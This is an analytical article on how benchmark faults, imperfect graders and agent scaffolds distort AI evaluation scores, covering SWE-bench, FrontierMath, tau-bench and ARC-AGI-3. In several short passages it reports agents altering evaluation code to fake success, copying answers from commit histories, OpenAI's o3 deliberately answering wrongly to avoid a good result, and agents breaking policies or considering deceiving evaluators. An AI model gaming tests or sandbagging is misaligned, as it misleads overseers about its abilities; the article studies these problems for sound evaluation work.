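METR's three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed only in how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated, and more attempts would not have shown which was right. Running more attempts also doesn't correct faults in a benchmark's tasks or grading. If the grader rejects correct solutions on 10% of the tasks, a perfect agent scores 90%, and a larger sample only makes that wrong score more precise. Finding these errors requires examining the tasks, the grader and what the agents did.

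### What audits of benchmarks have found

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500, all tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

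In 49 of these, the tests require details of the original repair. One task asks for a change that lets a diagram-drawing program read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for things missing from the description. For example, a programmer fixed three bugs at once in the mathematics library SymPy, but the task describes only one of them and tests all three.

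OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, and faulty tests cause failures, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. Suppose 10 of the firm's 100 tasks reject every repair, which makes the true rate of faulty tasks 10%. Agent A fails 38 tasks, including those ten, so an audit of the tasks it failed would find 26% of them faulty. If another agent solved every sound task, it would fail only the faulty ones, and the same audit would find 100% faulty.

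For SWE-bench Verified, the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500. This is a minimum, since OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks. The tests for those tasks probably don't reject most correct solutions, since o3 passes them consistently, but they may accept wrong ones. Even the minimum is well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that five leading agents had all failed, judged 14 invalid and extrapolated. They meant their criteria to be strict enough to give an upper bound, so the disagreement suggests that the estimated fault rate depends heavily on who audits the tasks and how thoroughly.

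OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated the flagged tasks and found 200 broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% are broken. This estimate covers the whole benchmark, but it assumes that every unflagged task is sound.

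Broken tasks do not always lower scores. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, which would be impossible if no agent could pass the 30% of tasks that are broken. Some tests check so little that incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents that reviewed the benchmark chose it in 4.1%.

FrontierMath, the set of advanced mathematics problems, had a similar history. Epoch AI first estimated, from second reviews of a random subsample, that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Because the early estimate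 used a random sample, it avoided the selection problem in OpenAI's 59.4%, but it would still have been too low if reviewers missed errors.

| Benchmark and auditor | Tasks reviewed | Faulty | Share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Brand and Denain | 40 of 85 that five agents all failed | 14 | 5% to 10%, extrapolated |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | At least 16% |
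| SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI | 286 flagged by a filter, out of 731 | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath, Epoch AI | The full set of 350 | 147 | 42% |

According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page that reposts Epoch's announcements, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. A benchmark with many faults can therefore still rank models reasonably well if the faults affect them all about equally, but it is much less useful for judging how close a model is to solving every problem.

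### Errors that raise scores

A model may have seen the test during training, which researchers call contamination. This is hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified because its problems and solutions come from public code. To check what models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini could reproduce the fix, including the line numbers, from a task's identification number alone.

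This kind of memory is especially useful when the tests are faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django web framework, requires an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not mention. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1, which was correct. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best published score rose in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. But OpenAI did not show that memory explains all 31 solutions, or measure how much it raises scores on sound tasks.

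An agent can also look up the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. Writing new tasks protects against contamination, but it does not stop an agent from looking up answers it can still access.

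Some agents tamper with the grader instead. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 METR report of agents that changed the evaluation code so that it recorded success regardless of what they had done. Designers can block each trick once they know about it, but more capable agents will probably find others.

Whether a success by an unexpected route should count depends on what the score is for. Cheating does take some skill, but if agent A copied 12 of its repairs from a later version of the firm's code, it will have nothing to copy from when the firm gives it new bugs. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so evaluators should ask whether a success would survive a small change in the setting.

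### Errors that lower scores

Agents can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability under test, and Kirgis and colleagues collected several cases. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, so the evaluation understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

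Refusals are harder to classify. The UK's AI Security Institute found that some models in a cybersecurity evaluation refused the task and others stopped engaging with it. The benchmark scored both as failures. That is reasonable for measuring how often the released model completes an attack, but misleading for measuring whether it has the skill, because someone may later find a way around the refusals. Kirgis and colleagues also cite tests by Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately gave wrong answers to science questions after reasoning that a good result would count against it.

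An evaluator should look hardest for the errors that would do the most harm if missed. A buyer loses money if a score is inflated. In a test for dangerous abilities, a deflated score is worse, because it could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

### Correcting a pass rate for an imperfect grader

If an evaluator knows how often the grader is wrong, it can correct the pass rate. Let θ be the true share of good answers, q₁ the share of good answers that the grader accepts, and q₀ the share of bad answers that it rejects. Medical statisticians call q₁ and q₀ sensitivity and specificity. The grader passes most of the good answers and some of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is

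p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language models used as judges:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the observed rate is 60%, and the grader accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 80% of bad ones. The true rate is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.7, or about 57%. The correction is small because the good answers wrongly rejected nearly offset the bad answers wrongly accepted. With the same grader, an observed rate of 30% would mean a true rate of about 14%.

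The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty. Dividing by 0.7 enlarges any chance error in p by a factor of 1.4. The evaluator also has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labeled as good or bad. With n graded tasks, m₁ good calibration answers and m₀ bad ones, the standard error is approximately

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ ) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

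With 100 tasks, the uncorrected 60% has a standard error of 4.9 points. If people have labeled 100 good and 100 bad answers, the corrected 57% has a standard error of 7.8 points and a 95% interval from about 42% to 72%. With 1,000 tasks, the corrected score's standard error falls to 4.1 points, but adding tasks cannot bring it below 3.5 unless people also label more answers. An evaluator with many tasks but few labeled answers would do better to spend money on labels than on more tasks.

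The formula can also give impossible results. If the grader above passed only 15% of answers, the corrected rate would be −7%, either by chance or because the values of q₀ and q₁ were wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small calibration sets make corrected scores unstable and that the calibration answers may not resemble those in the test. When evaluators use one calibration set for several models, the main risk is that the grader's accuracy differs between them.

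This last problem can reverse a ranking. Suppose 57% of agent A's answers are good and 50% of agent B's are, but B justifies its bad answers so persuasively that the grader accepts 40% of them, compared with 20% of A's. B's observed rate is 65%. Correcting it with the error rates measured on A gives 64%, so B appears well ahead of A.

It is easier to defend the assumption that a judge has the same error rate on both systems when they are versions of the same model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change to the model. In Kaplan's tests of two small models, most of the noise came from variation in the models, not from the judge. Under the formula above, however, the biases cancel only partially. The bad answers that the judge always accepts drop out of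 the comparison, but a true difference of ten points shows up as seven because the judge's mistakes make good and bad answers harder to tell apart. Kaplan also acknowledges that a judge will miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

### When graders disagree

A judge that gives consistent verdicts may still grade poorly. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) graded 2,160 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench in several ways. In this benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company policy and makes changes to a database. The benchmark's own grader compares the final database and the agent's actions with a correct answer. A language-model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read only the transcript, as a judge of a deployed service would have to.

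When the judge graded a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2% of conversations. The judge was more lenient in nearly all the disagreements. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark's grader failed, and failed only 17 that the grader passed. In one disputed conversation, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

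To find out which grader was right, two people labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing any grader's verdict. After weighting the sample to represent all 2,160, Im estimated that the benchmark's grader matched the people's final labels of task success 82% of the time, while the judge matched them 58% of the time. The judge wrongly passed about 40% of all conversations and wrongly failed about 2%. These figures imply that it passed roughly 97% of good conversations but failed only about 8% of bad ones. The denominator of the correction formula would be about 0.04, which would enlarge chance errors more than twentyfold, so no realistic calibration set could make the judge's scores reliable.

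Human reviewers confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed all 11, even when given the company's policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in the study, passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A rule that used no model, and only checked whether the database had changed when the task called for no change, also caught all 11. The comparison favors the rule, because an unexpected change was part of how Im defined the 11 cases. The rule also can't detect a change that was needed but had the wrong content.

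The human labels have limits too. The two labelers, Im and a colleague, agreed on policy compliance only 74% of the time, even after meeting to align their criteria, and settled the remaining differences by discussion. GPT-4.1 mini is also far from the best judge available, so its exact error rates are a poor guide to those of newer judges. Checking a judge against itself is no substitute for checking it against people.

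### Reading the logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that pass-or-fail results cannot expose most of these faults, and that evaluators should also analyze the logs, the records of what an agent received, did and submitted. They read hundreds of logs and compared the problems they found with published reports from safety organizations. Their list of threats covers four situations:

| Problem | What the logs have shown |
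|---|---|
| The score is too high | Agents found answers online, returned hard-coded solutions or altered the evaluation code |
| The score is too low | Tools were missing, graders had bugs, and models refused or underperformed on purpose |
| The score is a poor guide to real use | Instructions conflicted, agents hit time or token limits, pop-ups blocked them, or useful partial work earned nothing |
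| The agent is unsafe despite its score | Agents made refunds of more than twice the correct amount, broke policies or considered deceiving the evaluator |

Another threat to real use is that work can pass a benchmark and still be of poor quality, as with many of the code changes in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

They propose four principles for the analysis. The first is that the evaluator should decide what it wants to establish, because that determines how much evidence it needs. A few confirmed incidents are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, and the main danger is missing them. An evaluator estimating how much a shortcut inflates a score also needs to watch for false alarms. The second is to check that the logs contain everything relevant, including the agent's full instructions, because the evaluator can't tell whether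 an agent broke a rule without knowing the rules.

The evaluator then writes a rubric, a step-by-step procedure for labeling the behavior, and compares the rubric's labels with people's judgments on logs that weren't used to write it. Finally, the evaluator checks how the labels relate to the results. If the firm found that A had copied code in 15 runs but failed 14 of them, copying could explain only one percentage point of A's 62% score. Showing that a behavior causes success or failure requires an experiment.

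Kirgis and colleagues tried this on τ-bench Airline, an earlier version of one of the tests in Im's study, with 50 tasks and 13 models. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which stronger agents did worse. They then used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge from the logs of failed runs whether the benchmark was to blame, and checked the results by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading.

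Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues describe the original score, which was nearly 50% too low, as under-elicitation, although the agents did nothing differently. The two averages imply a pass^5 of only 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks. Removing the half of a benchmark that agents almost always fail will nearly double the score whether those tasks are faulty or just hard, so the conclusion depends on the manual check that found them faulty. A separate audit by researchers at Amazon gives that check some support, since 20 of the 24 tasks it flagged were among the 25 excluded.

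The logs also showed differences in behavior that the score didn't reflect. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, although their pass^5 scores were similar. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but a gap anywhere near that size would matter to an airline.

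### Can models read the logs reliably?

Long logs are too expensive for people to read in bulk, so evaluators usually have models read them. One objection is that these models can make the same errors as model judges, so someone would have to evaluate them too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behavior in a log is much easier than completing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than the extra runs the same money would buy.

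Their own data partly support the objection. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 τ-bench tasks as faulty, and the manual check confirmed 23 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which 24 were confirmed. Each model found over 90% of the 25 faulty tasks, but deleting every task GPT-5 flagged would also have removed 12 of the 25 sound ones. These detection rates may also be overstated, because the manual check followed an automated pass and could have missed the same faults.

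These error rates are unacceptable if a model makes the final decision, but quite good if it only selects tasks for people to review, as in the audit of SWE-bench Pro. The engineers confirmed 249 of the 286 tasks that the filter flagged, and the supervised agents confirmed 200, so OpenAI could drop the unconfirmed 13% to 30% before estimating how many tasks were broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks, so we don't know how many broken ones the filter missed. A random sample of them would give an estimate. For example, if engineers checked 50 and found five broken, the benchmark would probably contain about 45 more broken tasks than the audit counted.

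## How the software around the model changes the score

Even with sound tasks and a reliable grader, a benchmark measures a model together with its scaffold. The firm's 62% is agent A's score, and the same model might score higher or lower in another scaffold. Researchers disagree about how large these differences usually are and how often they change which model looks best.

### What a scaffold controls

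*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six parts: showing the model its surroundings, choosing what stays in its context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing files and notes, and checking results. Changing any of them can turn a success into a failure.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run's history outgrows that limit, the scaffold has to shorten it or stop. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) built a small scaffold whose parts they could switch off one at a time. With this scaffold, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded in 44% of its runs on 24 tasks in hospital web applications. When they turned off summarizing of old steps, the history outgrew the limit in 67 of 72 runs and the score fell to 5%. They had deliberately set the limit low. In ordinary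 scaffolds that used the models' full limits, summarizing occurred in only 2% to 5% of runs, so it could explain little of the difference between those scaffolds.

A scaffold can also give the model a kind of memory, for example by showing it a plan at every step. When Wang and colleagues removed the plan, the median length of GPT-OSS-120B's runs on the web tasks fell from about 176 steps to 63, and its score fell by 18 points. Qwen's score did not change. They then hid the tools behind a search function. The models often found the right tool and called it by name, but the scaffold rejected the call because it required a special command. GPT-OSS-120B lost about 15 points on the web tasks, though the loss varied a lot between runs. Qwen's score again did not fall.

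Scaffolds also differ in how they handle errors. OpenHands, a widely used open-source scaffold, ends a run after the same failing action several times in a row. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that this rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them with the model Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. In one task on a payments system, Kimi finished its design and then sent the same malformed command four times, so OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds. By contrast, a scaffold called PI sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs hung on a final command that never returned.

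The last decision is when to accept that the work is finished. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for small models that checks the files an agent has produced and, if the checks fail, rejects the agent's claim that it has finished. On 18 tasks that were not used to design the scaffold, switching off five of its six checks lowered the score by 15 points (95% interval 6 to 25).

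These parts also depend on each other. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding scaffolds along 12 dimensions, points out that an agent doesn't have to find the relevant code if the user directs it there. A search tool that is essential in one scaffold may therefore be useless in another.

### Dividing the variance between model and scaffold

If an evaluator runs several models in several scaffolds, each score can be written as a sum:

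score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run noise

The model effect is the difference between a model's average score across all scaffolds and the overall average. The scaffold effect is the same difference for a scaffold, averaged across all models. The interaction is the difference between a model's actual score in a particular scaffold and the score expected from those two effects.

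Suppose the firm's agents A and B share scaffold X and differ only in their models. The firm then tries both models in scaffold Y:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 62 | 54 | 58 |
| B's model | 58 | 60 | 59 |
| Average | 60 | 57 | 58.5 |

Each model's average differs from the overall average of 58.5 by 0.5 points, and each scaffold's differs by 1.5. From these effects alone, A's model should score 58.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 59.5 in scaffold X. It scores 62, so the interaction between model and scaffold is 2.5 points. Squaring the three effects gives their contributions to the variance, which are 0.25 (3%) for the model, 2.25 (26%) for the scaffold and 6.25 (71%) for the interaction.

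With an interaction this large, which model is better depends on the scaffold. A's model leads by four points in X and trails by six in Y. In a grid of two models and two scaffolds, the ranking reverses exactly when the interaction is larger than the model effect. A large scaffold effect alone can't reverse it, because it moves both models equally. The firm would also have to repeat its runs, because with one run per combination the interaction can't be separated from run-to-run noise.

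Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, repeating each combination three times. On average across four kinds of task, the model explained 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold 12%, the interaction between model and scaffold 12%, and differences between identical runs 18%. The scaffold and interaction mattered more on questions about long patient histories, where together they explained 40%. On clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, differences between identical runs explained more of the variance than the model did.

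### The thesis that scaffolds matter more

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) argues that on long tasks the scaffold often influences the score more than the choice between leading models of similar ability. Its theoretical case is that a model receives only what the scaffold puts in its context, retains nothing else between steps, and gets feedback on its mistakes only through the scaffold. According to the paper, a better model makes fewer mistakes, but what happens after a mistake depends on the scaffold.

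Recovery from a failure depends on both the scaffold and the model, because the scaffold must report the failure and the model must be able to act on the report. Li and colleagues classified 192 responses to failures in matched runs and found that the model had started 180 of them without any prompting from the scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues first cite public results from SWE-bench Pro. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold, a spread of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, a difference of 9.5 points. If both scores come from the benchmark's 731 public tasks, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because its standard error would be at most about 2.6 points.

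The comparison is still weak. It involves one model and two scaffolds, and picking the top six models on a leaderboard ensures that their scores are close. The numbers come from a page by Morph, which makes WarpGrep, a search tool for coding agents. Zhang and colleagues also report that WarpGrep added 2.1 to 2.2 points across models and reversed the order of two of them, which they take as a sign of interaction. But a nearly equal gain can reverse the order of two models only if they were almost tied or only one got the tool.

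Scaffolds can also differ in how easily an agent can find the answers. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), agents had web access, and 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the original fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Two published totals aren't enough to tell whether something similar helped Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro.

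The largest gaps between scaffolds come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In its results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, cited by Zhang and colleagues, moving from the SWE-Agent scaffold to HAL Generalist lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34%, GPT-5's from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's by nearly 48 points. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) introduced the leaderboard with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, because earlier results were hard to compare. Previous tests had covered four or more of those models in the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks.

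That benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the 95% interval for Sonnet's 34-point drop runs from about 16 to 52 points, which means the drop is real but its size is uncertain. The choice of scaffolds matters more for interpreting the drop. SWE-Agent has an interface designed for editing code, while HAL Generalist is a general-purpose scaffold that the team also used for reproducing research papers and for airline customer service. The result shows that an unsuitable scaffold can eliminate half or more of an agent's successes, but it is weak evidence about the difference between two scaffolds that a programmer would seriously consider. GPT-5 also dropped 34 points, so Sonnet led it by 22 points with both scaffolds.

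Many of the paper's other examples are gains reported by the people who built the scaffold, such as xAI with its own model Grok 4. Developers have little reason to publish a scaffold that made no difference. Epoch AI, whose monitoring is more independent, found that changing the scaffold shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### A controlled test of the thesis

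Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal scaffold had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten the history. The improved scaffold added retries and a way to shorten the history, and the full scaffold added checks at every step and the ability to return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
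|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance between models. All three models scored higher at each of the two steps from the minimal scaffold to the full one. The total gain averaged ten points, which is too large and consistent to be run-to-run noise.

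The ratio of 7.8 is much less informative, because the design almost guarantees a high one. The researchers chose models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. The choice of models is fair because their thesis covers only comparable models, but different scaffolds could have made the ratio larger or smaller.

They also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons as evidence of interaction between model and scaffold, but three equally good models would produce four or five by chance. If these agents vary as much as the typical one in Bjarnason's experiment, the average of two runs on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Eight of the nine differences between models within a scaffold were three points or less, and two of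 the rankings depend on a half-point difference, which is one task attempt in 200.

Splitting the variance the same way gives a very different result on data from Li and colleagues, who ran five models in four scaffolds on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The last column of this table combines interaction with run-to-run noise, because the two can't be separated with a single run per task.

| Grid | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
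|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, three similar models | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Li and colleagues, all five models | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Li and colleagues, the three highest-scoring models | 48% | 11% | 41% |
| Wang and colleagues, five open-weight models | 58% | 12% | 30% |

Removing two weak models from Li and colleagues' grid cuts the model's share of the variation in scores from 88% to 48%, even though the remaining scores are unchanged, so no single percentage can describe how much scaffolds matter in general. The third row supports part of the thesis, since among strong models the scaffold and its interactions matter about as much as the model. But most of that effect comes from how particular models perform in particular scaffolds, and little comes from some scaffolds being better for every model.

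### Mature scaffolds often differ little on average

Liu and Han reran the same agent with nothing changed, a control that most comparisons lack, to test whether a new scaffold altered more results than a rerun did. They tested seven models in Claude Code, the open-source coding tool OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line.

On the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that take people the longest, rerunning the same setup changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. Four of the models also attempted 445 other tasks, where the 90% intervals for eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds lay entirely within five points of zero. Averaged over those four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (interval −0.9 to 1.2), even though the text Claude Code sends with every step,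 excluding history, is about twenty times as long as mini-SWE-agent's.

There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set. OpenCode does not ask the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. 34 runs ended that way, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 long tasks but by less than two points on the others. Some of that 14-point lead is probably luck, because it is the largest of 21 such differences on the long tasks.

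*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), which is mainly about tokens, also found score differences of only 0 to 8 points between three scaffolds, though it used just 50 tasks and two models. Neither study shows that scaffolds make no difference, because both compared mature, widely used products, and Vats and Golev also gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions.

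*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows that a scaffold's effect can be small on average but large in particular cases. It analyzes about 60,000 safety results from six models in four configurations on four benchmarks. The scaffold alone explained roughly 0.5% of the variance, and its interaction with the benchmark explained 1.5%. But for a DeepSeek model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the choice of scaffold changed the safety score by as much as 47.5 points. The variance percentages are low partly because they refer to single answers, which vary far more than averages do, so they aren't comparable with the percentages in the table above.

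### Large interactions in frontier models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of research and reasoning questions for general assistants. One scaffold was a simple loop called ReAct, another wrote a plan before acting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. Before running the tests, Starace registered a prediction that scaffolds would matter less for the most capable models. The effect differed between models (p < 0.0001), but not in the way he predicted. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold, the largest gap in the study. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points.

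The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault between the test program and Anthropic's service, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had different tools, with a full web browser instead of a search tool. Opus gained about equally from the two planning scaffolds, which shared the same tools, so the gap could come from the planning, the tools or both. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual.

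Li and colleagues' results on Terminal-Bench 4 include the two strongest models in any of these grids:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |

Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks out of 63, which could easily be chance. But the gap between the models changes by 38 points from OpenHands to PI. That is about three standard errors, even without the precision gained by pairing results by task, so the change is probably real, although picking the most extreme of several comparisons tends to exaggerate its size. The data show convincingly that GPT-6 Astra's advantage depends on the scaffold, but not that Claude is better in any of the four scaffolds.

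### What could reconcile the findings

Scaffold quality explains much of the disagreement. The biggest score differences usually involve a scaffold that is bare, designed for other work, or badly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Once a scaffold reports errors, keeps the history within limits and lets the agent finish, further engineering may add little.

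Weaker models seem to need more help from the scaffold. With a model of about two billion parameters, Wang and Huang's scaffold scored 82%, while the best of three others scored 27%. In 53 of the 54 runs in the other scaffolds, the agent stopped within two minutes, although it had at least ninety. Wang and Huang also designed the tasks, so the gap may be larger than it would be on someone else's tasks, but a scaffold can plausibly fix early stopping. In Starace's study, however, Opus 4.7 gained more than weaker models, so model strength can't be the whole explanation.

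A model's training may matter more than its strength, because a model that has practiced with one scaffold's commands and messages may do badly with others. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while the original models varied far less. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training improved a Qwen model by 0.6 points in its developer's own scaffold but by 22.6 points in OpenAI's, which was unfamiliar to the model.

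Bjarnason's results fit this pattern: Devstral-2 did far better with nano-agent than with R2E-Gym, while Qwen3-32B did better with R2E-Gym. But a developer's own scaffold isn't always the best for its model. In Li and colleagues' grid, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, while OpenAI's Codex wasn't the best for GPT-6 Astra on any of them.

Task length also matters, because how a scaffold handles a full context only affects runs that fill it. The choice of scaffold should therefore affect scores more on longer tasks, as Zhang and colleagues expect. The studies here don't test this directly because they differ in too many other ways.

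### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold, which treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9% in a scaffold that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

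Astra scored 62.7% with the same scaffold as its competitors, so this is the right figure for comparing models, and the foundation uses it that way. The score still depends on the scaffold, because no model can be measured without one in a game that takes many steps. A standard scaffold may also suit some models better than others.

Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's support, which is the more relevant figure for someone who will use Astra with those features. It also shows that the model could do better than 62.7%. In a game with hidden rules, losing track of earlier observations makes it hard to play well, so better context management could plausibly make this much difference.

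The scaffold made the 37-point difference between Astra's two scores, but it can't play the games without a capable model. The Next Web's headline, "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model," is therefore only half right. To find out how much of the gain is particular to Astra, evaluators would have to test other models with context management of similar quality. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's score in the standard scaffold would wrongly attribute the whole difference to Astra.

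### Three ways to compare models

Evaluators can run every model in one scaffold, run a full grid, or use the best available scaffold for each model. Li and colleagues' results show how much the choice matters:

| Protocol | Claude Opus 5 minus GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4 | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| One scaffold for all | From +8 to −30 points, depending on the scaffold | Which model does better in this scaffold |
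| Full grid | −13 points on average over four scaffolds | How far the ranking depends on the scaffold |
| Best available scaffold for each | −3 points (57% against 60%) | Which model reaches the higher score with known scaffolds |

Evaluating models with one scaffold is cheap and easy to repeat, and Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for this. But the result holds only for that scaffold. An evaluator who chose PI would report a very different gap from one who chose OpenHands.

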